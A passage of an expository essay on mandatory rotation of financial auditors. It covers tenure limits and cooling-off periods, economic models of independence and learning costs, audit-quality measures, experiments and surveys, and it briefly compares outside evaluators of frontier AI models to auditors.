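# Mandatory rotation of auditors and evaluators: the evidence and its fit for AI testing

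## What rotation rules require and how their effects are measured

Mandatory rotation requires an organization to change its outside auditor after a fixed number of years. Such rules come mostly from company law. Each year, an outside accountant examines a company's published accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot see the books themselves. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, especially Enron's, lawmakers worried that auditors had grown too close to the companies they checked. United States law began to require a regular change of the individual in charge of each audit, and the European Union later required a change of the whole firm. Developers of advanced AI models now let outside organizations test their systems, which raises the same worry about those testers.

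Every rotation rule trades accumulated knowledge of the client for a fresh view. Suppose an auditor has learned over eight years that one of a client's warehouses tends to count returned goods twice. A successor may question things the old auditor had stopped questioning, but has to discover the warehouse problem again and may miss it in the first year. The learning cost of rotation is the extra work and missed problems that come from not yet knowing a client. Montenegro, Meira and Silva (2023), in *The investors' prospects on mandatory auditor rotation*, describe the dispute over these rules in much the same terms, and cite research in which a successor who specializes in the client's industry makes up for the lost knowledge.

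### Who hires the auditor

The company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Under the European law reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* (2016), a "public-interest entity" (broadly, a listed company, bank or insurer) appoints its own auditor for at least a year and may renew the appointment. In the United States, the audit committee, a group of board members independent of management, is formally responsible for the choice, but managers may still have a large say. Hamilton (2011) reports a discussion among advisers to the American audit regulator in which one speaker saw a growing consensus that chief financial officers were still driving the choice.

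An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to please it, which is called reappointment pressure. If an audit earns a firm $500,000 a year in profit and the firm expects to keep the client for another 20 years, refusing to approve a doubtful figure puts up to $10 million at risk, ignoring interest. If a rotation rule ends the engagement after one more year, the refusal risks only $500,000. But in the second year of a ten-year limit, the firm still has eight years of profit to lose, so such a limit relieves the pressure mainly towards its end. Throughout the engagement, the auditor also has reasons to resist the client. *A Review of the Academic Literature of the Different Shades of Audit* (Detzen and Gold, 2019) lists regulatory enforcement, lawsuits and loss of reputation among them.

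The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code, defines the familiarity threat as the threat that a long or close relationship with a client will make an accountant too sympathetic to the client's interests or too accepting of its work. It can arise without a financial incentive. An auditor on a guaranteed salary could still come to trust a finance director whose figures have checked out for nine years, and stop asking for the invoices. IESBA (2025) distinguishes this from the self-interest threat, where a financial interest sways judgment, and the intimidation threat, where pressure does. Reappointment pressure falls under those two threats.

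The difference matters because a rule may fix one problem but not the other. Replacing the individual who leads the audit breaks a personal tie, but the firm still wants next year's fee. A single ten-year appointment that the client could not end early would remove most of the pressure to please the client, but familiarity could grow for ten years. Regulators have not always focused on the same problem. When the American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), consulted on firm rotation in 2011, its chairman spoke of "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The European audit regulators' committee, CEAOB, says the EU's limits are meant to address the familiarity threat and reinforce independence.

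### What a rule rotates, and on what terms

Under audit firm rotation, the company must replace its whole audit firm. This ends both the outgoing firm's audit fees and its staff's personal ties to the company. It also requires the most new learning, because the departing staff take their working knowledge with them.

Partner rotation replaces only the individual who leads the audit and signs for it (the "engagement partner" or "key audit partner"). The client keeps the same audit firm, including its files and most of the people who know the client. Montenegro and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that a new partner does not help much if the lack of independence comes from the firm's culture.

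Team rotation replaces the staff below the partner who do the testing, either all at once or in stages. These staff deal with the client's bookkeepers every day and may stay for years when only the partner changes. A firm can stagger the changes so that the team always includes someone who worked on the previous year's audit.

Every rotation rule has three settings. The first is the tenure limit, the maximum number of consecutive years it allows before rotation. Montenegro and colleagues report limits of five years for partners in the United States and seven in the EU, where the basic limit for firms is ten.

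The cooling-off period is the time that must pass before a rotated auditor may come back. A very short one would turn rotation into a brief absence, after which everyone resumes the old relationship. EU partners may return after three years, and Portugal's rules let a departing firm return after four. The international ethics code is stricter with engagement partners: IESBA's *The Restructured Code* refers to a required five consecutive years away. For firms there is a further loophole to close, since the large audit firms belong to international networks and a sister firm could simply take over. Article 17 closes it within the Union, as the text in Better Regulation shows, by barring other members of the old auditor's network as well. (The same term, cooling-off period, also covers the wait before a person may move from auditor to client or back.)

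Extensions can affect how long an audit firm may stay more than the basic limit does. EU member states may let a company keep its firm for 20 years if it puts the audit out to public tender, or for 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. They may also set a limit below ten years. When the permitted period ends, a company can still ask the national authority for up to two more years on an exceptional basis, under a clause that appears in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. A "ten-year rule" may therefore allow ten years in one country and more than twenty in another. A tender also differs from rotation because the incumbent can win it, and competing may even make the incumbent more eager to please the company.

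### What researchers measure

Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, concluded from an overview of several countries that research had not proved that the benefits of firm rotation outweigh its costs. This is hard to prove partly because nobody can observe audit quality directly. Most academics still define it as the probability that an auditor both finds a material problem, meaning one large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, and reports it. An auditor needs competence to find such a problem and independence to report it.

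A clean opinion on sound accounts looks the same whether or not the audit was thorough. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) discuss a thought experiment in which two auditors approve the accounts, one after almost no work and the other after a thorough audit. Serious errors are rare, so both are probably right, but the first is right by luck. Researchers who want to know whether rotation helps must therefore look for other signs of good or bad audits, and they use six in particular.

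**Discretionary accruals.** Accruals are the difference between profit and cash received, which arises because accountants record sales before customers pay and spread costs over time. If a company reports a profit of $10 million and cash from operations of $6 million, its accruals are $4 million. Researchers then use a statistical model, usually fitted to companies in the same industry and year, to predict the company's normal accruals from its sales growth and equipment. If the prediction is $3 million, the remaining $1 million is "discretionary". Researchers assume that this amount reflects management's choices and that a strict auditor would have allowed less of it. Some studies keep the sign, to detect inflated profits, and others use the absolute size. The estimate of normal accruals can be wrong. A company that wins an unusual contract or changes its business will show large discretionary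 accruals without any manipulation, and a company whose whole industry inflates its profits may show none.

**Going-concern opinions** are published warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers of a company that cannot repay a loan, for example, will press the auditor hard to leave the warning out, so many researchers treat issuing it as a sign of independence. This measure applies only to companies in trouble, so it cannot be used to judge audits of healthy ones. It may also mislead, because an auditor who has issued the warning has less to fear from a lawsuit if the company fails and might do less work on the rest of the accounts.

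**Accounting conservatism** means recognizing losses sooner than gains. Suppose a company learns in November that a customer will probably fail to pay it $2 million, and that it will probably win $2 million in a patent case. If its accounting is conservative, it records the loss this year but waits for the court's ruling before recording the gain. Researchers measure this asymmetry across many companies and interpret more of it as a sign of stricter auditing. But too much caution is also an error, and it can let managers hold back profit to report in a bad year. In studies of rotation, the measure is also ambiguous because a new auditor may insist on caution either out of healthy suspicion or for lack of enough knowledge of the client to judge.

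A **restatement** is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If a company reported a profit of $50 million for 2021 and in 2023 corrects it to $41 million, the auditor of the 2021 accounts missed the error or let it pass. Restatements come closer than the other measures to an observed audit failure, but they leave out errors that nobody discovers, and an auditor who checks little still has a perfect record if the client never has to restate. Montenegro and colleagues cite one American study in which discoveries of past errors rose after partner rotation, which suggests that new partners catch errors their predecessors missed. They cite another in which accounts were more likely to need later correction when a new partner had audited them, which suggests that new partners miss more while they are learning about the client. Confusing the year of an error with the year of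 its discovery could reverse either result.

Major restatements are also very rare. The Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, counted them among 4,668 American audits that the PCAOB inspected between 2009 and 2022, in figures published by the directors' association NACD. The inspectors judged about 31% of the audits deficient, but only 37, under 1%, led to a major restatement. At that rate, two or three major restatements could be expected in a study of 300 rotations. Even if rotation doubled that number, the difference would be hard to tell from chance.

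**Audit fees and audit hours.** Suppose that in a new auditor's first year, hours rise from 5,000 to 5,600 while the fee falls from $1 million to $900,000. The extra hours could reflect closer scrutiny or just time spent getting to know the client. The lower fee could be a discount to win the client, which the firm hopes to recover later. Fees are harder to interpret than hours. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) note in *Measuring Audit Quality* that a high fee may reflect more work, a charge for taking on a risky client, or even a lack of independence. Hours measure effort more directly, and effort does seem to matter. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that extra effort made a good rating from the firm's own inspectors more likely. They also found that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that ended up being inspected,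 which were often predictable. A rise in hours after rotation might therefore partly reflect an expected inspection.

Two groups of researchers have checked these measures against outside evidence of bad audits, and their results do not fully agree. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, an early version of Aobdia's study, used confidential results for 3,997 audits that PCAOB inspectors had reviewed, typically in about a week of fieldwork each. The inspectors found the work insufficient in 27% of them. The probability of that finding was 11 percentage points higher when there was a restatement, but only 2 points higher with a sizeable increase (one standard deviation) in the absolute value of discretionary accruals. Going-concern opinions were associated with worse audits, although they are usually read as a sign of better ones. Together the public measures accounted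 for 6% to 15% of the likelihood of a bad inspection result. The published version, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality*, compared fifteen academic measures with both the regulator's and the firms' own inspections. Only three matched both: restatements, audit fees, and a company's tendency to report a profit just above zero.

Rajgopal and colleagues took their bad audits from 141 enforcement cases and 153 lawsuits. Restatements again did best, predicting all six of the most common accusations against auditors, while discretionary accruals predicted none. The test was demanding because the comparison companies had also been accused of misreporting, though their auditors had not been blamed. But most of the cases were settled without a court establishing that the audits were bad. Inspection results are also an imperfect measure, because inspectors judge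 whether the auditor did enough work, not whether the accounts were right.

None of the six measures captures audit quality directly, even with good data, because published accounts are the joint product of a company and its auditor. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, call audit quality "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the company's own reporting. If accruals fall after a rotation, the new auditor may have been stricter, or the company may have had less to hide that year. Likewise, a study that finds no change does not show that rotation has no effect, because the measure may have been too imprecise to detect one. I would put most weight on results that appear in several measures with different weaknesses, and least on results from discretionary accruals alone, although many studies of rotation rely on that measure.

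### Evaluators of AI models

An AI evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests an AI model or examines the developer's safety practices. It might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or check whether the developer guards the model against theft as well as it claims. The evaluations relevant to rotation are those of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. Like an auditor, an evaluator checks claims that the public cannot check, but the conditions differ. A financial auditor examines a year that has ended, against detailed published standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems change constantly, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are only beginning to form.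 Access to non-public information usually depends on a contract that the developer negotiates case by case, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators therefore face a second form of reappointment pressure, because even one that takes no fee can lose its access and be unable to test the next model.

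## What theory predicts when an auditor's tenure is limited

Most economic arguments about rotation go back to two papers from 1981. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) introduced the definition of audit quality that most academics still use. Audit quality is d × r, where d is the probability of finding a problem that exists and r is the probability of reporting it once found. Supporters of a tenure limit expect it to raise r, and opponents expect it to lower d. They can both be right, so whether a limit improves audit quality depends on which effect is larger.

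### What an auditor stands to lose

DeAngelo's other paper of that year, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, deals with the income an auditor expects from keeping a client. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarize the reasoning in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. DeAngelo assumed that an audit costs less once the auditor has learned how the client works. A rival would have to do that learning again, so the incumbent can charge more than its own costs and still keep the client. Firms bidding for a new client expect this later surplus, called a quasi-rent, so competition drives their first-year fees below cost, a practice known as low-balling. The quasi-rent then repays the first-year loss.

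Suppose an audit costs the auditor $1 million in the first year and $800,000 in each later year, and the incumbent can charge $830,000 in those later years. An auditor who expects to stay for eleven years will collect ten surpluses of $30,000, or $300,000 in all, ignoring interest. Competing firms will therefore bid the first-year fee down to about $700,000. Under a six-year tenure limit, the auditor collects only five surpluses, or $150,000, and the first-year fee falls only to $850,000. The limit halves the first-year discount and raises the average yearly fee from about $818,000 to $833,000, because the start-up cost is spread over fewer years. Some low-balling should remain under a limit. Montenegro and colleagues cite research from Italy showing that incoming auditors still charged 16% less than normal under a nine-year rule.

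This surplus is the source of reappointment pressure. In the example, an auditor dismissed after one year loses $300,000 of expected income if there is no tenure limit, and $150,000 if the limit is six years. The first-year discount does not directly affect the auditor's choice, because that money is gone whether or not the auditor reports a problem.

But the same income gives auditors a reason to be honest. A firm that hides one client's problem may lose other clients if the truth comes out, and DeAngelo treated the surplus expected from all of them as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose a firm has 200 other clients, each worth $150,000 in future surplus, or $30 million together. If hiding a problem carries a 5% risk of discovery, and discovery would drive away a fifth of those clients, the expected loss is $300,000, twice the $150,000 the firm would protect by pleasing the client.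 A firm with only ten other clients has an expected loss of $15,000, so it has good reason to give in. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

A tenure limit reduces both the future income an auditor could protect by giving in to a client and the income from other clients it would put at risk by doing so. If the limit halves the future income from every client, the large firm weighs $75,000 from that client against $150,000 from the others, the small firm weighs $75,000 against $7,500, and neither changes its decision. In this simple version, a limit changes the decision mainly near the end of an engagement, when little income remains from that client but more is still to come from the others.

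Some evidence suggests that auditors' concern for their reputations can outweigh the temptation to favor a client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how individual audit offices treat their larger clients, whose fees they have the most reason to protect. Among companies that might have been in financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern opinions. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals. Both findings fit the reputation explanation, but the support is modest because Aobdia's comparison with inspection results casts doubt on both measures.

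Simunic and Stein had several objections to DeAngelo's account. In 1986 nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. Without one, the incumbent would gain no cost advantage from learning, and bidders would not have that reason to offer a discount. Simunic and Stein also found the link between the bond and the discovery of problems vague. A firm with more to lose has a clear reason to report the problems it finds, but it is less clear how far this makes it better at finding them. Early tests had also failed to settle whether large firms' audits were better. When 51 listed companies moved between large and smaller audit firms in 1973–79, share prices moved in the predicted directions, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

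### When a newcomer does better

A newcomer that is more willing to report problems can still do worse than an incumbent if it finds too few of them. If 1,000 sets of accounts each contain one material problem, an incumbent with d = 0.80 and r = 0.70 finds 800 of the problems and reports 560, so its audit quality is 0.56. A newcomer with d = 0.60 and r = 0.90 finds 600 and reports 540, for a quality of 0.54. If the newcomer's d is 0.65 instead, it finds 650 and reports 585, for a quality of 0.585, which is higher than the incumbent's.

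The two are equal when the newcomer's d is about 0.62. More generally, the newcomer must find at least a certain share of the problems the incumbent would find, and that share is the incumbent's r divided by the newcomer's. Here it is 0.70/0.90, or about 78%.

Rotation is therefore more promising where incumbent auditors suppress a lot of what they know. If incumbents report 95% of the problems they find, a newcomer who reports everything must still find 95% as many to match them, and so can miss very little while learning the job. If incumbents report only half, a newcomer who reports 90% can find little more than half as many and still do better.

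A long relationship can harm detection as well as reporting, which the example leaves out. Familiarity can lower d, and an auditor may also prefer not to find what it would rather not report. In either case, a new auditor's d may be closer to the incumbent's than the new auditor's lack of knowledge would suggest.

### How learning costs depend on the length of the term

A newcomer does not remain a newcomer. Suppose that its detection starts a fraction g below its full level and catches up evenly over L years. After t years, the remaining shortfall is g(1 − t/L), and it reaches zero when t = L. On a graph, the shortfall forms a triangle with height g and base L, whose area is gL/2. Spread over a term of T years, this gives an average shortfall of

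gL/(2T), for L no greater than T.

With the figures above, a newcomer starts at d = 0.60 and works up to 0.80. The starting value is a quarter below the full one, so g = 0.25. If catching up takes three years, the results for different terms are as follows.

| Length of term | Average shortfall in detection | Average d | r needed to match the incumbent's 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
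| 5 years | 7.5% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 years | 3.8% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 20 years | 1.9% | 0.785 | 0.71 |

With a ten-year term, reporting has to improve only from 0.70 to 0.73 to make up for the auditor's learning period, but with a three-year term it has to reach 0.80. Terms shorter than L are worse still, because the auditor leaves before it has finished learning. The average shortfall is then g(1 − T/(2L)), or about 17% for a two-year term.

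The last column assumes that r stays the same throughout the term. If r starts high and declines as the auditor grows familiar with the client, the auditor is most likely to report problems when it is least able to detect them, and average quality is lower than average detection and average reporting imply. A longer term also gives familiarity more time to grow. The formula accounts for learning but not for familiarity, so it cannot identify the best tenure limit by itself.

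Companies also change auditors without a rule, so the rule causes only part of the learning loss. If a company would otherwise have kept each auditor for 20 years, a ten-year limit raises the average shortfall from 1.9% to 3.8%. Many companies keep their auditors long enough for such a limit to affect them. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) cites British figures for 2012, when about half of the companies in the FTSE 350 share index had kept the same auditor for more than ten years and about a quarter for more than 20.

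The sizes of g and L are uncertain. The same paper cites studies in which lawsuits against auditors and fraudulent accounts were more common in the early years of an engagement, which suggests that new auditors miss things. But those studies come from countries where companies chose when to change auditor. Montenegro and colleagues point out that such changes often follow a disagreement or financial trouble, and a company in trouble is more likely to produce bad accounts whoever audits it. The studies may therefore overstate the harm from a change that the law imposes on every company. The straight line is also a simplification, and if auditors learn fastest in the first months, the triangle overstates the loss.

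### The argument that rotation weakens independence too

Arruñada and Paz-Ares argued in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors* (1997) that rotation could lower both auditors' competence and their independence. Their point about competence resembles the learning argument, since compulsory rotation destroys an auditor's knowledge of a client, a "specific asset" worth little anywhere else. They concluded that this loss raises the cost and price of audits, as does the rule's distortion of competition. One distortion is that the firm best placed to do the work cheaply cannot compete for it once its term ends.

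More surprisingly, they argued that auditors would have fewer incentives to behave independently, "at least for diversified auditors", meaning firms that do not depend heavily on any one client. DeAngelo's bond helps explain why diversification might matter. In the earlier example, the large firm stood to gain $150,000 by pleasing a client and to lose $300,000 from its other clients. Suppose it also hopes to sell that client consulting work worth $100,000. Without a tenure limit, the gain of $250,000 is still below the expected loss, so the firm refuses. The limit halves the original gain and the expected loss but does not affect the consulting work. The firm now stands to gain $175,000 and lose only $150,000, so it gives in.

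The result can reverse for the small firm if it also faces an expected fine of $100,000 for hiding the problem, on top of the $15,000 it might lose from other clients. Without a limit, it gains $150,000 by giving in and risks $115,000. With the limit, it gains $75,000 and risks $107,500, so it has reason to refuse. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the effect of a limit depends on the auditor's other incentives. A firm that relies mainly on its reputation with many clients has the most to lose from a limit, because the limit makes each of those clients less valuable.

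The argument rests largely on modelling. *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2007) found that a 1995 study by Arruñada and Paz-Ares relied on mathematical models and computer simulations, with no evidence from the Spanish audit market, although professional bodies later cited it as if it had measured the effects of Spain's rule. In their 1997 article, Arruñada and Paz-Ares did claim support from industry data and some evidence from countries with rotation rules. Their work makes a good case that rotation could weaken independence, but a simulation cannot establish how often it does.

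### The last term

Under a tenure limit, an auditor in its final term knows that the client cannot reappoint it, so it has less reason to please the client. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* applies this reasoning to Italy, where auditors could serve three terms of three years, and finds more conservative accounting in the third term.

An auditor in its final years with a client also has less reason to invest in knowing that client. Suppose a detailed study of how the client records its stock costs $60,000 and saves $15,000 of work in every later year. With eight years left, the study saves $120,000 and is worth doing, but with two years left it saves only $30,000, so an auditor that considers only its own costs will skip it. If the study would also have uncovered errors, audit quality suffers. The same reasoning applies to training new staff on the client or replacing a testing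 method that has stopped working well.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on who will see the work afterwards. When only the partner changes, according to an article from Singapore Management University (SMU), an incoming partner who finds last year's audit unsatisfactory may tell others in the firm, so the departing partner has a reason to do good work. When the whole firm changes, the successor is a competitor with no reason to keep quiet about problems. It may even exaggerate its predecessor's mistakes, since errors in the old accounts are easier to correct while someone else can take the blame. Either way, careless work in an auditor's final year is riskier if a new auditor will review it.

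An audit firm may also have reason to please the client during its last term. A firm that can return after a four-year cooling-off period has some reason to leave on good terms, as does one that hopes to sell the client tax advice once the audit ends. Both incentives create a weaker form of the pressure to win reappointment. A long cooling-off period reduces the incentive created by a possible return, but not the one created by future tax work.

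### Where later models disagree

Later models reach different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how an auditor's future income affects its reporting. The usual case for rotation assumes that the client can pressure the auditor by threatening to take that income away. This threat works only if the client would gain something by carrying it out. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* cites a 1990 model by Magee and Tseng in which the value of keeping a client endangers independence only in limited circumstances. If auditors hold all the bargaining power, for instance, the client has nothing to gain by threatening to leave, so there is little pressure for a rotation rule to remove.

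Dordzhieva (2022), in *Disciplining Role of Auditor Tenure and Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, compared auditors' incentives with and without mandatory rotation and identified conditions under which rotation makes them less independent. In her model, the prospect of a long tenure can discipline auditors because they have a lot to lose by giving in to a client early on. Rotation shortens the tenure, so they have less to lose. This mechanism is close to DeAngelo's bond and works only if giving in puts the auditor's future income at risk. If nobody finds out, or the client rewards the auditor for its help, the prospect of a long tenure is a reason to go along with the client.

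Lu and Sivaramakrishnan (2009), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, modelled opinion shopping, in which companies look for an auditor likely to give them the opinion they want. In their model, some auditors lean towards caution and others towards leniency, and companies try to hire the kind they prefer. Mandatory rotation then improves investment decisions at some companies and makes them worse at others.

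*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* leaves the pressure to please the client out of its formal model. In the model, a company seeks money for a project that may be worthless, and investors provide it only if the auditor's report is good. The auditor never rejects a sound project but may miss a bad one. It chooses how hard to work by weighing the cost of effort against the legal costs it would face after a failure. The probability that it catches a bad project is inversely proportional to a parameter for its cost of effort. If that parameter is a third higher for a newcomer than for the incumbent, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the same gap as in the example above. The model assumes such a gap only for clients with weak internal controls, where knowledge of the company matters most.

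The paper then compares rotation with a compulsory tender, in which the incumbent may bid. The incumbent knows whether the client's controls are weak, but its rivals do not. A rival that bids low will too often win clients that are expensive to audit, so rivals bid cautiously, which lets the incumbent charge more than its costs. On average, a tender therefore produces higher fees than rotation, but also more informative audit reports because the incumbent often stays. The company does better with a tender when the incumbent's knowledge is worth more than the extra profit the incumbent earns.

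Rotation lowers fees in the tender model because it removes the profit of a well-informed incumbent, which saves the company more than it loses by hiring a less efficient auditor. Arruñada and Paz-Ares expected rotation to make audits more expensive, but they were making a different comparison. The model's result on quality follows closely from its assumption that auditors report whatever they find, which fixes r at 1, so rotation can only lower d. The paper does argue, outside the formal model, that a tender need not harm independence, because a company that must accept the lowest bid cannot easily punish an auditor for an unwelcome opinion. That argument is weaker for real companies, which can consider more than price.

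Other researchers have fitted models to data on actual audits and then simulated mandatory rotation. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, modelled audit firms and clients who both plan ahead. They found that longer tenure improves audits, makes them cheaper to produce, lowers fees and reduces misstatements, and that mandatory rotation disrupts these gains. This is stronger evidence for the learning argument than an invented example, since the size of the effects comes from data. The effect of rotation is still simulated, however, and the result will be wrong if auditors who face a fixed departure date behave in ways the model does not capture.

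Gerakos and Syverson (2015), also cited in *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, estimated that listed companies in the United States would lose about $2.7 billion in value if they had to change audit firms after ten years, and $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion if they had to change after four. The larger loss for the shorter term is consistent with the learning formula. But the estimate measures what audits are worth to the companies that buy them, and some of those companies would count a stricter auditor as a loss.

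## Laboratory experiments and surveys of auditors and companies

In experiments, researchers can observe how auditors behave when they know they must leave, instead of assuming it. They randomly assign participants to play auditors with or without a rotation rule, so troubled clients are no more likely than others to change auditor. Van Elten (2018) reviewed the experimental literature in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research* and found that many studies reproduced the incentives rotation creates, but few varied audit firm rotation itself.

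### Biased reports, bargaining and personal ties

In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had some participants play managers, who made investments, and others play auditors, who issued reports. They compared four regimes: no requirement, required retention of the auditor, required rotation, and both together. Auditors were less willing to bias their reports in management's favor in the two regimes with rotation. In the other two, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several periods, which led to more favorable reports. Required retention alone therefore did not substitute for rotation, even though it should partly protect auditors from dismissal.

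The managers in long relationships also made higher investments. If those investments were sound, losing them would be an economic cost of rotation, separate from the cost of a new auditor learning about the client. If managers invested more because they expected a lenient report, the extra investment would be part of the problem that rotation is meant to fix.

Auditors exert much of their influence by negotiating with managers before the accounts are published. For example, a manager might value the company's unsold stock at $10 million when the auditor thinks $8 million is right. In *The impact of auditor rotation on auditor-client negotiation*, Wang and Tuttle (2009) had participants bargain over asset values of this kind with and without mandatory rotation. With rotation, auditors negotiated less cooperatively, the agreed values were closer to what the auditors wanted, and more negotiations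 ended without agreement. This suggests that rotation makes auditors firmer, but firmness improves the accounts only if the auditor's figure is better than the manager's, and a real auditor who is new to the company may insist on $8 million because they don't know the stock.

Van Elten's own experiment tested the effect of personal ties, with 240 students in 16 sessions. An investor decided how much money to give a manager, and a randomly drawn multiplier determined how much it grew. The manager proposed an amount to return, the auditor replied with messages from a fixed list, the manager made a final offer, and the auditor approved or rejected it. The game lasted 15 rounds, according to the experiment's registration, *External Rotation and Auditor-Client Negotiations*. Some auditors moved to a new investor and manager after every round, while others kept the same ones. A rejection cost the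 manager 50% of the round's payoff in one version and 5% in the other.

The auditors who stayed formed closer relationships with their managers, as supporters of rotation would expect. But they also negotiated more constructively and were more willing to reject a bad outcome. Van Elten found that investors were best protected when the auditor stayed. These benefits disappeared when a rejection cost the manager only 5%.

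The two experiments gave managers different powers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Dopuch and colleagues. Van Elten's managers could not dismiss an auditor who stayed, so those auditors did not have to worry about reappointment. In the experiment by Dopuch and colleagues, managers could choose whom to keep, and long relationships produced biased reports. Together the results suggest that the threat of dismissal does more harm than familiarity. This evidence is weak, since the games differed in other ways and 15 rounds with a stranger create much less familiarity than nine years with a finance director. Van Elten's auditors who stayed also had a practical reason to be strict, because rejecting a poor offer in one round could bring a better one in the next.

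### When suspicion backfires

*The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) examined whether the effect of rotation depends on how an auditor thinks about the client. An auditor can ask how likely the manager is to be honest, or how likely the manager is to be dishonest. The questions are logically equivalent, but the second directs attention to reasons for suspicion, so the researchers treated it as the skeptical frame of mind.

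Thomson Reuters reported that 226 students took part in an experiment in pairs, one as manager and one as auditor, for 20 rounds over about 90 minutes. Half worked under rotation. The auditors chose between high and low effort. Low effort was cheaper, but auditors preferred it only if the manager was unlikely to report aggressively, according to The CFO's *Mandatory audit rotation big threat to scepticism, say academics* (2015).

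Skepticism led to more effort without rotation, but with rotation the skeptical auditors were more likely than the trusting ones to choose low effort (64% versus 53%), according to Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism*. The researchers attribute this to people looking for evidence about whichever possibility they are assessing. When assessing whether a manager is dishonest, an auditor who has dealt with that manager for many rounds can find reasons to believe it, but a newcomer finds few and relaxes. A newcomer assessing whether the manager is honest also finds little evidence for it, and so works harder.

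Rotation therefore improved audits when the auditors were trusting and worsened them when the auditors were skeptical. A press release from Gies College of Business (2015), where one of the researchers taught, covered only the second effect in its headline, which was that rotation "inhibits rather than encourages auditor skepticism". That effect is arguably the more important one, since professional standards already require auditors to be skeptical. The percentages deserve some caution because the groups were small. Half of the 226 students were auditors, so each figure describes about 28 people if the four conditions were equal in size. The figures also come from press reports that predate a one-page correction to the article (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2024).

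### What a laboratory leaves out

The main omission in these experiments is the effort of learning a large organization. A student who meets a new manager loses some knowledge of one person, which Bowlin and colleagues showed can matter, but does not have to learn how 40 subsidiaries record their sales. The experiments mostly measure auditors' willingness to report problems and provide little evidence about their ability to find them. They may therefore make rotation look better than it would be at a large company.

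Auditors also rotate faster in laboratory experiments than in practice. In Van Elten's experiment, the rotating auditors changed clients after every round, while real rules let auditors keep a client for several years. Most participants are students who risk only a small payment. They have no professional license to lose and no other clients who might hear about a bad audit.

*Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, by Winn, partly addressed this problem by using experienced professional auditors. The auditors reduced their effort in the year before a mandatory change of partner, which supports the theoretical worry about an auditor's last term. They increased their effort when an inspection by the regulator was likely, which partly offset the decline. Winn found no evidence that upcoming rotation or the risk of inspection affected the size of the corrections auditors proposed, so the decline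 was in work rather than in willingness to challenge the client. The experiment tested a change of partner within a firm, and a firm that must hand over to a competitor may behave differently.

### Opposite answers from Italy and the United States

In 2002, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan surveyed people who worked under Italy's nine-year limit for audit firms. According to a summary by Carrera and colleagues, 69% of managers approved of mandatory rotation and 14% viewed it negatively. Among external auditors, 69% said that more frequent rotation would help their independence. Most of those interviewed thought the rule had either reduced the costs of switching auditors or left them unchanged. Researchers can check that belief against fees and hours. The Bocconi researchers were more reserved than their respondents, and warned that rotation might be merely a "persuasive" solution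 to the problem of independence.

A year later, the United States General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got nearly the opposite answer. Congress had considered mandatory firm rotation after Enron's collapse but asked for a study instead. For *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), GAO surveyed all 97 audit firms with at least ten listed clients, and 74 replied (76%). It also sampled 330 listed companies from the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, and 201 finance chiefs (61%) and 191 audit committee chairs (58%) replied. Response rates among smaller audit firms, smaller companies and foreign companies were only 16% to 30%, so GAO did not generalize from their answers.

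Among these main groups, 85% of audit firms, 92% of finance chiefs and 89% of audit committee chairs expected the costs of mandatory rotation to exceed its benefits. About 79% of both firms and companies thought that changing auditors raised the risk of an audit failure in the new auditor's early years. More than 83% of those with a view said that a new auditor needs at least two to three years to know a company well enough to work without extra resources, which is close to the three-year learning period in the earlier worked example. 59% of audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other work as a term neared its end, and most of those firms agreed that this would increase the risk of a failure.

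GAO also used the most common answers to estimate the cost of a new auditor's first year.

| Extra cost in the first year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Audit work, as a share of the usual annual cost | 21% | 39% |
| Audit firm's marketing, as a share of the first-year fee | 6% | 11% |
| Company's search for an auditor, as a share of the first-year fee | 1% | 14% |
| Company's help to the new auditor, as a share of the first-year fee | 11% | 39% |
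| Total above the usual annual cost | 43% | 128% |

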